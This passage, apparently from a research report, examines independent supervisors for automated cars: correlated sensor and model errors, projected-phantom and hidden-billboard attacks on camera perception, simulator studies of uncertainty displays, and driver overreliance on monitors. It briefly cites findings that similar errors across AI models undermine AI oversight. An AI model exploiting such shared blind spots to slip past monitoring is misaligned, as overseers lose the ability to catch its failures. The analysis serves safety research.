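A different kind of sensor removes some of these links. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight that blinds a camera while radar still measures distances. The benefit is smaller when a fault affects several sensors at once. If the car's record of where its sensors point is wrong, each sensor can appear to work properly while the car puts objects in the wrong place. Software can also freeze or delay the sensor data before the car combines it. An outside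 supervisor with its own camera and computer should avoid many of these faults, unless it takes its data from the same faulty source.

Even sensors that work on different principles can share a weakness. Radar and lidar software sometimes has trouble telling a stationary object from the background, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), so both may miss the same stopped vehicle. The paper also describes how a car that loses steering control on a slippery road may not be able to brake in time as a backup, because steering and braking both depend on the tires' grip.

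Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than their other methods did, but the errors were still far from independent. Real cameras, radar and lidar differ from one another more than five views of a digit do, so their errors might be less correlated.

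The second sensor must also be able to detect the danger. Radar is useful for finding a truck in the lane but cannot detect a painted line. For the worn merge, a detailed map or the paths of earlier cars would probably add more, because neither depends on how the paint looks today. The geometric lidar check by Bansal and colleagues has a similar advantage for solid obstacles, because it doesn't rely on training examples that could have the same gaps. It would not catch the car following the wrong line until something solid was in the way.

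Proving that two systems are independent enough is harder than making them different. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly estimate that, for cars, showing that the correlation between the two systems' errors is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, or 1.5 trillion labeled video frames under their most favorable assumptions. A supervisor that only warns can be useful without that level of proof, but its maker could not honestly multiply the two systems' error rates and advertise the result as the combined error rate.

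### Images meant to deceive

Both systems can fail together by chance or because someone deceives them on purpose. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a remote attack on camera-based driver assistance that can be carried out with a drone. *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarizes work by Nassi and colleagues in which a projector casts a flat image, called a phantom, of a pedestrian or road sign onto the surroundings, and the car's software detects it as a real object. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that uses print instead. The attacker hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed, so nobody has to be present when a car passes the billboard. A hidden stop sign, for example, could make a car brake suddenly and cause a collision.

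An image that deceives the primary system may also deceive the supervisor. Some attacks exploit quirks of one network that a different network may not share. A phantom can work without such quirks because it resembles a real person or sign, which is what any camera-based detector looks for. The threat model in *bAdvertisement* assumes that any driver-assistance system that sees the advertisement will respond to the hidden sign. Because this is an assumption, a supervisor's designer cannot use it to estimate how often an attack would fool both systems.

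A useful check would therefore test for something the phantom lacks. *Ghost Attack* attributes the weakness to the loss of depth. A projected pedestrian is flat, so a sensor that measures distance should find only the road or wall behind it. This check would be weaker against a fake sign printed on a real billboard, because the billboard is a solid surface where the sign appears to be. A map of known signs might help, but it would also flag real signs that are new or temporary.

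An attacker could also target the supervisor. Fooling either system alone is enough to set off a disagreement monitor, whereas suppressing its warning requires both systems to make the same error. A poster that fooled only the supervisor could cause a false alarm every time a car passed. If the poster fooled only the primary system, the warning would be correct but might come after the car had already braked.

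### Does a better primary system leave less to catch?

Engineers are likely to fix the failures that are easiest to find and understand, and those that remain may be difficult for every system, including the supervisor. Suppose a primary system fails at 10 of 1,000 merges with worn lane markings, six times because of quirks in its software and four times because the paint is too faint for any camera. A camera-based supervisor catches the six software failures. An update then fixes five of those and one of the faint-paint failures. The supervisor catches one of the four failures that remain, so its recall falls from 60% to 25%. The car is safer, with three missed failures instead of four, but the supervisor now contributes much less.

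The monitor would raise false alarms even if the primary system made no mistakes. In the MIT image test, the monitoring network, VGG, would have disagreed with a perfect primary network on 29% of the photographs, and every one of those flags would have been wrong.

The formula from Gottschalk and colleagues gives a less pessimistic result if the correlation between the two systems' failures stays the same while both improve. The supervisor then catches a roughly constant share of a shrinking number of failures. The outlook therefore depends on whether the systems' mistakes become more similar as they improve.

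More capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between the mistakes of accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and similar designs.

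This evidence applies only indirectly to cars. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while carmakers collect their own driving data and use different sensors, which could make their systems' errors less correlated. But carmakers all train their systems for the same roads, and any system will have trouble detecting a lane line that has worn away.

A supervisor's maker would have to measure again, after each major update, how much the supervisor's failures overlap with the primary system's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating this measurement for AI models that check one another's software, and warns that buying the models from different companies is weak evidence of independence. In a car, the measurement takes longer as the primary system improves, because estimating the overlap to within ten percentage points takes about 100 failures, and failures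 become rarer.

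## Do drivers take over better when they are shown the system's uncertainty?

Researchers have tested uncertainty displays in driving simulators, but none of these experiments used a real supervisor. The researchers set the displays in advance to match the conditions, so a high reading always meant a difficult situation. Drivers with a display generally avoided a collision by a wider margin than drivers without one, but they did not clearly react sooner. These results suggest what a very good supervisor might achieve, though most come from small groups of people in short drives. The main experiments simulated Level 3 driving, and the display showed the automation's own uncertainty, as a built-in monitor would.

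Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had people do other tasks while a highly automated car drove. Some saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, and others did not. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something at its current speed and direction. They were also more aware of what was happening on the road and knew more about the automation's limits. They trusted the automation more, even though the symbol repeatedly showed them that it could fail.

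### A heartbeat on the dashboard

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) measured the effects in more detail. Thirty-four people each spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car that drove along a British motorway at 70 mph while they searched for targets on a tablet. The fog had four levels, with visibility from about a kilometer down to 91 meters. For half the participants, the instrument panel showed a beating heart and a number. The heart rate went from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the panel turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The researchers chose a heartbeat because people's hearts beat faster under stress.

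The automation failed once, near the end of the drive. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another car was passing on the right. Both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before the collision would have happened. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect.

| Measure | No display | Heartbeat display | p-value |
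|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | 0.032 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | 0.010 |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | not significant |
| Correct answers about the traffic | 49% | 68% | 0.037 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 5.53 | below 0.001 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.88 | not significant |

Drivers with the display did not start to respond significantly sooner, but they swerved less sharply and kept farther from a collision, probably because they had prepared better. In the 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest and the heart rate was at its maximum, they spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and 22 points less looking at the tablet than in the previous 40 seconds, when the air was clear. The control group's gaze hardly changed, even though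 the fog was just as visible to them.

Trust followed the same pattern. The experimenter asked drivers to say, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. The display group's answers fell by about 16 points with each step of thicker fog, while the control group's did not change significantly. Some drivers may have just converted the number on the dashboard into a percentage. But the display group also solved fewer searches as the fog thickened, so the display affected their behavior too.

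The size of the safety benefit is less certain. The shortest time to collision differed by an average of 1.1 seconds between the groups, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. An experiment with 17 people in each group needs a difference of about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference here was 0.77 standard deviations, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

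The result for situation awareness is also weaker than it looks. Halfway through, the researchers froze the simulation and asked each driver four questions about the surrounding traffic. The display group answered 46 of 68 correctly, and the control group answered 33 of 68. The statistical test treated all 136 answers as independent, but a driver who had just looked up would probably do well on several questions.

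The experiment also can't show whether drivers benefited from knowing the level of uncertainty or just from a reminder to look up. A plain "watch the road" message 40 seconds before the failure might have worked as well.

### Moving the display to the edge of vision

Drivers spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat display, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. They solved fewer searches than the control group, even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. A display that needs constant checking takes away some of the benefit of a Level 3 car.

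In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019), Alexander Kunze tried to fix this with a light strip above the center console and vibration motors in the seat. The strip was off when uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, the light grew longer and redder, and at the highest level it pulsed. The seat vibrated at each increase. Kunze decided against the green, yellow and red of traffic lights, partly because color-blind drivers have trouble telling them apart.

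Twenty-four people tried both this display and the heartbeat display, in separate 20-minute drives with one failure each.

| Measure | Heartbeat display | Light and vibration | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s | 0.020 |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 1.99 s | 1.25 s | 0.086 |
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty first rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s | 0.006 |
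| Gaze on the road at the highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% | 0.002 |
| Gaze on the display at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% | below 0.001 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.25 | 3.08 | below 0.001 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 3.13 | below 0.001 |

The time drivers took to look at the road may matter most for a supervisor. EvoEye, the simulated collision monitor, gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds on the highway. If drivers took an average of 7.8 seconds to look up, many would look up only after the crash. Drivers who felt the seat vibrate would have a better chance of avoiding it, but they would still need time to understand the situation and respond.

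Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the light and vibration. One said they would definitely notice the light, but had to keep checking the number in case it had changed.

Kunze changed the display's location, its form and the sense it relied on at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The light strip was directly above the tablet, where drivers were already looking, so it might be less noticeable to someone looking down at a phone. There was no group without a display. Although the new display took less effort, drivers did not solve significantly more searches with it. With both displays, variation in the time between heartbeats dropped when uncertainty was high, which can be a sign of stress. But electrodes came loose during some drives, and Kunze advises caution with that result.

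### Saying which part of the driving is in doubt

At the merge with worn lane markings, a supervisor could show uncertainty for the steering alone instead of for the whole car. In another experiment for the thesis, 20 people used two displays in turn, one with a single icon for the whole system and one with separate icons for steering and speed. An icon turned red and shook when uncertainty was high.

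This test was closer than the others to what an independent supervisor would face, because the system failed without issuing a takeover request. In one failure, the car did not steer properly into a curve where the lane markings were fading. In the other, it did not brake for a vehicle ahead in fog. Drivers had four seconds to respond. They had no tablet task and were told to watch the driving, so their job resembled that of a Level 2 driver.

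Separate icons made no significant difference overall. In the curve, the shortest time to collision averaged 1.39 seconds with two icons and 1.20 seconds with one. On the straight road, it was about 2.3 seconds with either display. Kunze also checked whether separate icons would lead drivers to take over only the function marked as uncertain. Six of the 20 drivers did so with two icons, and six did so with one. Ten drivers preferred two icons, eight preferred one, and two were undecided. Every driver had an uncertainty display, so the experiment can't show whether either version helped with silent failures.

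The journal version, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues), reports that takeovers improved most among less experienced drivers. Perhaps experienced drivers could already work out whether the steering or the braking had failed. But an effect seen in only some of 20 drivers could easily be due to chance, and the interviews suggest that the extra workload limited the benefit.

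### When a display competes with a video

The largest experiment found no benefit from an uncertainty display on its own. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, put 215 people in a simulator and showed them a 14-minute recorded drive as if the car were driving itself. They watched short documentaries on a simulated head-up display, which puts images in the driver's view of the road.

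One group saw only the documentaries. A second also saw colored bars beside them, which grew and changed from green through yellow to red as the drive became more difficult. For a third group, the picture disappeared at difficult moments while the sound continued, and a message told them to check the environment. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

On average, people with no extra help looked at the video area for 7.9 minutes. Those shown only the bars looked for 8.5 minutes, which was not significantly different. Interruptions reduced the average to 6.3 minutes, and interruptions with bars reduced it to 5.9, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. Both groups also looked at the video area less while the picture was on, so the effect lasted beyond the interruptions.

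Near the end of the drive, a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road. In the combined gaze maps, the group that saw only the bars looked at the pedestrian late. This comes from one researcher's review of the maps, not a statistical test. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they noticed special signs along the road, so it is not clear that people who spent more time looking at the road noticed more.

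Interruptions seemed to have little downside. The groups rated the system's usability similarly and remembered about as much from the documentaries. But nobody had to take over, so the experiment does not show whether interruptions make takeovers safer. The head-up display was also partly transparent, so the eye tracker could not distinguish watching a documentary from looking through it at the road.

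Gerber and colleagues set the level shown on the bars by combining ratings from eighteen experts, not by measuring an automated system's uncertainty. The experts watched the drive and continuously rated how stable or complex it was, each from one perspective, such as what a machine could sense or how hard it would be for a human to decide what to do. Drivers may not have found changes in the level useful, especially on familiar local roads where they could judge the traffic themselves.

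Several differences could explain the contrast with the heartbeat experiment. A documentary is probably harder to stop watching than a repetitive search task. Kunze and colleagues had also given their participants 30 to 40 minutes of practice with several emergency maneuvers, so those drivers had good reason to expect trouble. Their panel flashed red when uncertainty rose, whereas the bars changed gradually.

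### An early alert before the takeover request

A simpler option is to tell drivers that they may soon have to take over. Tekkesinoglu and Lars Kunze (not the Kunze who designed the heartbeat display) tested such an alert in an online study with 60 people, reported in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2025). Participants experienced simulated takeover requests in different traffic and with different distractions, with and without an earlier alert about the system's uncertainty.

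With the early alert, participants felt better prepared, rated the amount of notice and the alerts' effectiveness more highly, and better understood why they had to take over. Fatigue, stress and trust had less influence on the results. Switching from another activity to driving was still difficult under heavy distraction, though the early alert made it slightly easier.

An online study can test whether people understand a message and think it came early enough. Participants' ratings are weaker evidence about safety than steering and braking in a simulator, because people can feel prepared and still respond badly. Takeover requests also followed the alerts in this study. Many of an independent supervisor's early alerts would not be followed by a takeover request, and drivers might rate them less favorably.

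### A vibration that is deliberately vague

Vibration can also show where a danger is and the system's uncertainty about it. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a belt with 16 vibration motors on 14 people. They drove a simulated car themselves, so the study tested the display but not takeovers from automation. The belt vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, starting nine seconds before a possible collision and getting stronger as the time ran out. If the system could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions once a second.

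In thick fog, drivers could see only 33 meters ahead. Driessen compared three versions of the belt by how close drivers came to hitting slower vehicles:

- With a belt that signaled only when the machine knew the lane, which also required the vehicle to be within 33 meters, the shortest time to collision averaged 1.24 seconds.
- With the moving vibration for vehicles farther away, it was 2.59 seconds.
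- With a belt that always knew the exact lane, it was 3.9 seconds.

Both differences were statistically clear. However, the moving vibration also warned drivers earlier, which could explain all of its advantage. To isolate the value of showing uncertainty, the researchers would have needed a belt that warned equally early but guessed the lane. The result still matters for choosing a supervisor's warning threshold, because if drivers can use a vague warning, waiting for certainty may waste time they need.

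Drivers found the vague signal much less useful when they could see well. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in the foggy tunnel but only 0.16 in light rain that did not block their view. A driver on a clear road might react similarly to a supervisor that warns of a possible steering error without showing where.

### Number, bar, symbol, light or vibration?

No experiment has compared all these ways of showing uncertainty under the same conditions, and results from different simulators are hard to rank. The light and vibration have the best direct evidence, because the same people used both of them and the heartbeat display. Their main advantage seems to be that drivers can notice a change without looking for it.

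A number is precise, but drivers have to look at it and remember the last reading to notice a change. It may also suggest more accuracy than a supervisor can deliver. A few clearly different levels would be easier to justify. Kunze and colleagues argue that several levels help drivers more than an on-off symbol, because drivers in their experiment adjusted their trust and behavior step by step. However, they did not test an on-off version of their display.

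Faces show large differences in uncertainty clearly, but subtle expressions are hard to tell apart, so bars can show more levels. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers with a seven-bar display took over faster than those without one, even though they had spent longer looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less, whereas drivers in Beller and colleagues' experiment trusted it more. Either change could be an improvement, depending on whether drivers had trusted the automation too much or too little.

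Color helps people recognize which picture is meant to be more urgent. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), 46 people sorted pictures of a road by urgency. Each set varied one of 11 visual features, such as color, size or the sharpness of an edge. Color hue gave the most consistent order, with average scores of 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, where 1 is perfect. Edge sharpness scored only 0.77 and 0.59. Flashing and movement also generally did well. People sorted the pictures on a computer screen, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would notice the changes in a moving car.

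Kunze and colleagues had planned to ask about uncertainty but switched to "urgency" because people in a pilot study had trouble with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability. Ordinary drivers may have the same trouble, but urgency and uncertainty are different. At the worn merge, a supervisor may estimate that an error is unlikely when the driver still needs to look up immediately, because the barrier is only a few seconds away. A display that shows only the probability of an error doesn't show how little time the driver has.

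### What a 20-minute drive cannot test

One failure in 20 minutes is far more than a driver should experience on the road. Kunze and colleagues chose a single failure because repeated ones would be even less realistic, but their participants had just practiced emergencies and knew that the automation could fail. A driver who has gone months without a failure may pay much less attention to the same heartbeat display. The researchers cite earlier work in which people missed changes on visual uncertainty displays after watching them for a long time.

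The scripted displays also produced none of the false alarms that a real supervisor would. At the false alarm rate estimated earlier, the MIT supervisor would wrongly flag nearly two minutes of a 20-minute drive. Seat vibrations that frequent might annoy drivers so much that they turn them off. Drivers might accept a light more readily because they can ignore it, but it might also be less effective for the same reason.

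Fog is easier to understand than most causes of uncertainty, because drivers can see it and know why it might impair a sensor. When a camera confuses two painted lines on a clear day, the road looks normal and the driver has no obvious reason to believe the display. Testing that case would require an experiment in which the automation fails silently on an ordinary-looking road, the display is sometimes wrong, and one group has no display.

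## Do drivers come to rely on the monitor instead of watching the road?

Drivers probably do come to rely on the monitor to some extent, and the harm depends largely on how many failures it misses. Accurate displays led to safer takeovers in several simulator experiments, but a display that is usually right also gives the driver a reason to look away. If the monitor then misses a failure, that driver may do worse than one who never had a monitor. Almost all the evidence comes from simulators with scripted warnings. The experiments used collision alarms, takeover requests, or displays of the automation's own reliability like those a built-in monitor would provide. None used an independent monitor.

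### Faster takeovers, less time watching

Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 people in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some of them had a display of seven bars that showed how well the automation could cope, with a red mark near the bottom for the point below which it might no longer perform properly. Drivers with the display looked away from the road for longer than those without it, but they took over faster.

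The drivers with the bars may have learned when to trust the car, looking away while the bars were high and looking up when they fell. If so, the time away from the road was a benefit, at least at Level 3. But they may instead have stopped judging the road themselves and relied on the bars. Their lower trust in the automation fits the second explanation slightly better, because people who trust a car less would normally watch it more.

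Total time looking away and takeover speed can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that drivers will look away more and respond quickly when the bars fall. Telling them apart requires a failure that happens while the bars are still full. If drivers with the display notice the failure as often and as soon as drivers without one, they have kept checking the road, but if they notice it less often, they have come to depend on the display. The snow experiment did not include this case, because the bars gave advance notice of the takeover.

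*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, reviews several other displays, which had different effects on attention. With a colored bar that showed the reliability of adaptive cruise control, drivers did less of their other task and braked about four seconds sooner when the automation failed. With a head-up display of six indicators, drivers looked at the display for longer than they looked at the road, although they liked it better than a simpler version. A monitor can therefore distract drivers from the road even when they are doing no other task.

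### Acting on a warning, relaxing in silence

A driver can depend on a monitor in two ways, which Meyer calls compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is the tendency to act when a warning comes, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing as long as none comes. At the worn merge, a driver who looks up when the light comes on is complying, while one who keeps reading a phone because the light is off is relying on the monitor.

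According to Meyer's analysis, false alarms should weaken compliance because they lower the system's precision, and misses should weaken reliance because they make its silence less likely to be right. Yamada and Kuchar (2006), in *Preliminary study of behavioral and safety effects of driver dependence*, found roughly this pattern when they varied the accuracy of a warning system in a driving simulator. When the system missed more threats, people drove more slowly, which suggests that they relied on it less. When its precision fell, they took longer to respond with the accelerator and brake.

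Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, tested how 70 people in a driving simulator responded to collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The sound came from the console in one experiment and from different positions in the other. In both, drivers reacted to the alarm and swerved better when the alarms were more reliable, but some still crashed after reliable alarms.

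The worst alarm in that experiment was far better than a real supervisor is likely to be. Even if every disengagement counted as a failure, the MIT supervisor's warnings would be correct for only about 20% of their total duration. Drivers might respond even less to such a supervisor, but the experiment can't show how much less.

Drivers would probably not ignore the monitor completely. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to how good the warnings were, and kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were particularly hard to ignore when they appeared as part of the information the students were judging. A monitor that draws its warnings over a picture of the lane might likewise get more of a driver's attention than it deserves.

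The two responses are not always separate. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both responses, while misses reduced only reliance. A driver who has had several false alarms may decide that the whole system is poor and stop trusting its silence as well as its alarms, which would at least get the driver to watch the road again.

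Driving experiments differ on whether false alarms or missing alarms damage trust more. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) found that false alarms reduced trust and slowed braking, but that missing alarms reduced trust more. Missing alarms also delayed drivers' recognition of danger, and the delay was significant among those who trusted the system too much. In *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid drivers* (2004), 120 drivers received alerts when they were less than two seconds behind the car ahead, and they kept a safer distance than 15 drivers without alerts. Frequent misses had no significant effect, but frequent false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily.

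### Why experience teaches the wrong lesson

Drivers in these experiments met enough misses to learn from them, but a driver on the road would not. In the earlier example of one six-second failure in 100 hours, the MIT supervisor, with its assumed error rates of 9.6%, would be wrongly silent for about 0.6 seconds, or about one in every 565,000 seconds of silence. A broken supervisor that never warned would be wrong for only one second in 60,000.

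When failures are rare, a monitor's silence is nearly always right, so drivers could come to rely on it whether the monitor is good or useless. False alarms, however, would come many times an hour. Everyday experience would therefore weaken drivers' response to warnings while giving them little reason to doubt the silences.

Wording the warning so that drivers only have to check the road could limit the damage. Checking takes a second or two, so it can be worth doing even if most warnings are false, while taking over each time would soon be tiresome. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) tested a notice of this kind, in which drivers were told to be especially alert because they might have to take control. The simulated highway drive lasted 32 minutes and had 16 places where the car might lose track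 of its lane, so the task was close to the one at the worn merge.

In one study, some drivers received notices only when there was a real failure, while others also received many false alarms. Drivers were least likely to take over before the car began to drift when false alarms were common and they could not see why the car was drifting. Late responses were also more common among drivers who received false alarms. The researchers connect this to the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms teach people to disregard true ones. Drivers still rated the notices as useful and acceptable, so asking them whether they like a monitor may not reveal that they have begun to respond to it less.

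This experiment provides some of the most relevant evidence for a supervisor, but it had only 34 drivers across eight combinations of conditions, or about four for each. A few unusually cautious or relaxed drivers could have affected the comparisons.

### Bars, a takeover request or nothing

Hopkins compared the seven bars from Helldin and colleagues with a plain takeover request. Her 36 drivers were 25 to 30 years old and had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Each made four drives of about six minutes in a simulated Level 2 car, with a self-paced tablet task. Everyone drove twice without a display. For the other two drives, 19 people had the takeover request and 17 had the bars.

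In each pair of drives, one had predictable failures and the other unpredictable ones. In the predictable failure that Hopkins analyzed, the car followed the line at the edge of the road into a right-turn lane at an intersection instead of going straight. Drivers had learned about this weakness in training and could see the intersection coming. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason.

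The takeover request came six seconds before each failure, with a beep and a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The bars began their final fall 26 seconds before the failure, dropping from six to five. They reached two, below the red mark, six seconds before the failure, with the same beep.

| Failure and display | Hands on wheel before failure, without → with display | Took over before failure, without → with display | Tablet use in the last 30 seconds |
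|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, takeover request | 21% → 95% | 5% → 37% | no significant change |
| Predictable, bars | 47% → 100% | 18% → 94% | no significant change |
| Unpredictable, takeover request | 6% → 100% | 0% → 41% | down 26% |
| Unpredictable, bars | 0% → 94% | 0% → 82% | down 40% |

Both displays helped more when drivers could not predict the failure from the road. With the takeover request, drivers put their hands on the wheel 2.4 seconds sooner at predictable failures and 5.0 seconds sooner at unpredictable ones. With the bars, they did so 3.7 and 6.3 seconds sooner. The tablet results fit this pattern. Without a display, drivers used the tablet 36% less before predictable failures than before unpredictable ones, because they could already see the intersection and cut back on the task by themselves.

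The bars look much better than the takeover request at getting drivers to take over early, but the comparison favors them. Every large drop in the bars was followed by a failure, so they gave a 26-second warning that was never wrong, which Hopkins acknowledges is unfair to the takeover request. She also told drivers with the bars that they could take over before the beep whenever they thought it necessary. At the intersection, the group with the bars was already better prepared when driving without a display, with 47% of hands on the wheel compared with 21% in the other group.

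Many drivers seem to have relied on the beep, waiting for it before getting ready to steer. Drivers with the bars put their hands on the wheel about five seconds before the failure on average, roughly one second after the beep, although the bars had been falling for more than 20 seconds. Waiting for a warning is reasonable if it always comes, but risky otherwise.

Drivers may have watched the road while they waited. Hopkins recorded their eye movements but had not analyzed them, so the thesis does not establish where they looked while the bars were high. It reports no significant increase in tablet use at any point, which is mild evidence against overreliance. Trust in the automation rose with both displays, even though their main purpose was to warn that it was about to fail.

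### When the warning does not come

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, included failures to warn, which Hopkins left out. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 rode in a simulated automated car, half of them while searching for a letter on a tablet. Each person made six 18-minute drives, with an event about once a minute. In each event, the car correctly warned of an obstacle, failed to warn of one, correctly stayed silent on a clear road, or issued a false takeover request.

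Each drive had 15 events, so reliability levels of 93%, 80% and 60% mean one, three and six errors. All the errors in a drive were of the same type. Misses reduced trust more than false alarms did, especially at the lower reliability levels. Drivers took about 0.41 seconds longer to respond in the next takeover after a miss and about 0.14 seconds less after a false alarm, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

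It is surprising that drivers responded later after a miss, because a driver who has just learned that the system can fail to warn them should watch the road more closely and respond sooner to the next obstacle. Chen and Liu suggest that misses left drivers less ready and less in control. Drivers may also have come to doubt every message from the car and hesitated before acting. The order of events may explain some of the delay too. In a drive with six misses among nine events, at least one miss must directly follow another. If the researchers counted the second miss as the "next takeover", some of the delay reflects the lack of a warning for that event.

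Takeovers were also 0.65 seconds slower with misses than with correct warnings. The gap was largest among people with the tablet in the most reliable drives, who took 6.09 seconds instead of 4.52. At the simulated speed of about 43 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in those extra 1.57 seconds. The paper does not make clear whether these figures describe the missed event itself or the one after it. If they describe the missed event, they are consistent with overreliance, since the delay was greatest among busy drivers whose warnings had almost always worked.

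Another experiment suggests that making a monitor less sensitive can keep drivers watchful. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people supervised simulated cars with automatic emergency braking that either missed some dangers, worked perfectly, or braked when it should not have. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive systems and responded better to a potentially fatal failure. More automation made drivers respond worse to that failure, regardless of the type of error.

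A monitor's recall and its driver's attention are linked, so a developer who improves recall may make the driver less attentive. It would still be odd to design a monitor to miss failures deliberately.

### Does it matter how the maker describes the monitor?

A maker could try to prevent overreliance through wording, for example by stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Li, Ye and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a simulator (*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, 2025). An automated car approached a foggy intersection, reported whether it had detected a pedestrian and suggested either braking or driving on. The person had seven seconds to choose. The car's advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

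Before each of 16 short drives, a message described the system in positive or negative terms, such as "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure. The wording made no significant difference to trust, to how often people followed the advice or to how aware of the situation they felt. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because each group had ten people and the messages gave no exact percentages.

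Actual reliability mattered more. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.09 in the least reliable group to 4.05 in the most reliable one, while self-rated situation awareness fell from 3.26 to 2.74. One person in the group with perfect advice said she had practically stopped observing the surroundings by the last few drives, even though the researchers told participants before each drive that the next system was a different one from a different supplier.

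The awareness scores are weak evidence that the others did the same. The questionnaire also asked how unstable and complex the situation was, and Li and colleagues averaged all nine answers, so bad advice could raise the score without making anyone watch more closely. Participants' behavior is more reassuring. They followed the advice 100%, 76% and 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as it was right, and they made the correct choice in 98% of all drives. Most of them must have looked at the intersection and decided for themselves. But they had seven seconds and a prompt every time, whereas a driver has neither when the supervisor misses a failure.

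The paper also compares false alarms with misses, but it contradicts itself about which event was which, so the comparison is hard to use.

### A break-even rule

A monitor can make drivers less watchful and still be worth having. Let *a* be the share of failures that a driver catches in time without a monitor. With a monitor that flags a share *r* of failures (its recall), the driver catches a share *c* of the failures it flags and a share *b* of those it misses. If the driver watches the road less closely when the monitor is silent, *b* is lower than *a*.

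share caught with the monitor = rc + (1 − r)b

The monitor helps if this is greater than a, so b must be greater than (a − rc) / (1 − r). The table applies the rule to a driver who would catch 80% of failures alone. The human figures (a, b and c) are illustrative, not measured.

| Recall (r) | Response to warnings (c) | The monitor helps if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.575 |
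| 0.90 | 0.95 | any value will do |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 or 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Wang and Zhou's lane-keeping monitor reached a recall of 0.47 in its offline test. If a driver catches 80% of failures without a monitor and responds to 95% of correct warnings, a monitor with a recall of 0.60 does harm only when the driver catches fewer than 57.5% of the failures it doesn't flag. With a recall of 0.90, the driver catches 85.5% of all failures by responding to warnings, so the monitor helps even if the driver never looks up without one.

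False alarms can remove this margin. If they reduce c to 0.80, the driver does no better with a warning than without one, which leaves no room for b to fall, however high the recall. A driver who has stopped watching the road and learned to ignore the light could do even worse. Late warnings have the same effect as ignored ones, because c includes only the failures the driver catches in time.

Inattentive drivers lose less by relying on a monitor. A driver who would catch only 30% of failures alone would catch 36% with a monitor that has a recall of 0.60, even if they responded to just 60% of its correct warnings and caught no other failures (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36). The same monitor could help a driver who plays games on a phone but harm one who had been paying attention.

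Higher recall does not guarantee a better result either. If c is 0.95, a monitor with a recall of 0.60 and a driver who stays as watchful as before would together catch 89% of failures, compared with 85.5% for a monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a driver who has stopped watching.

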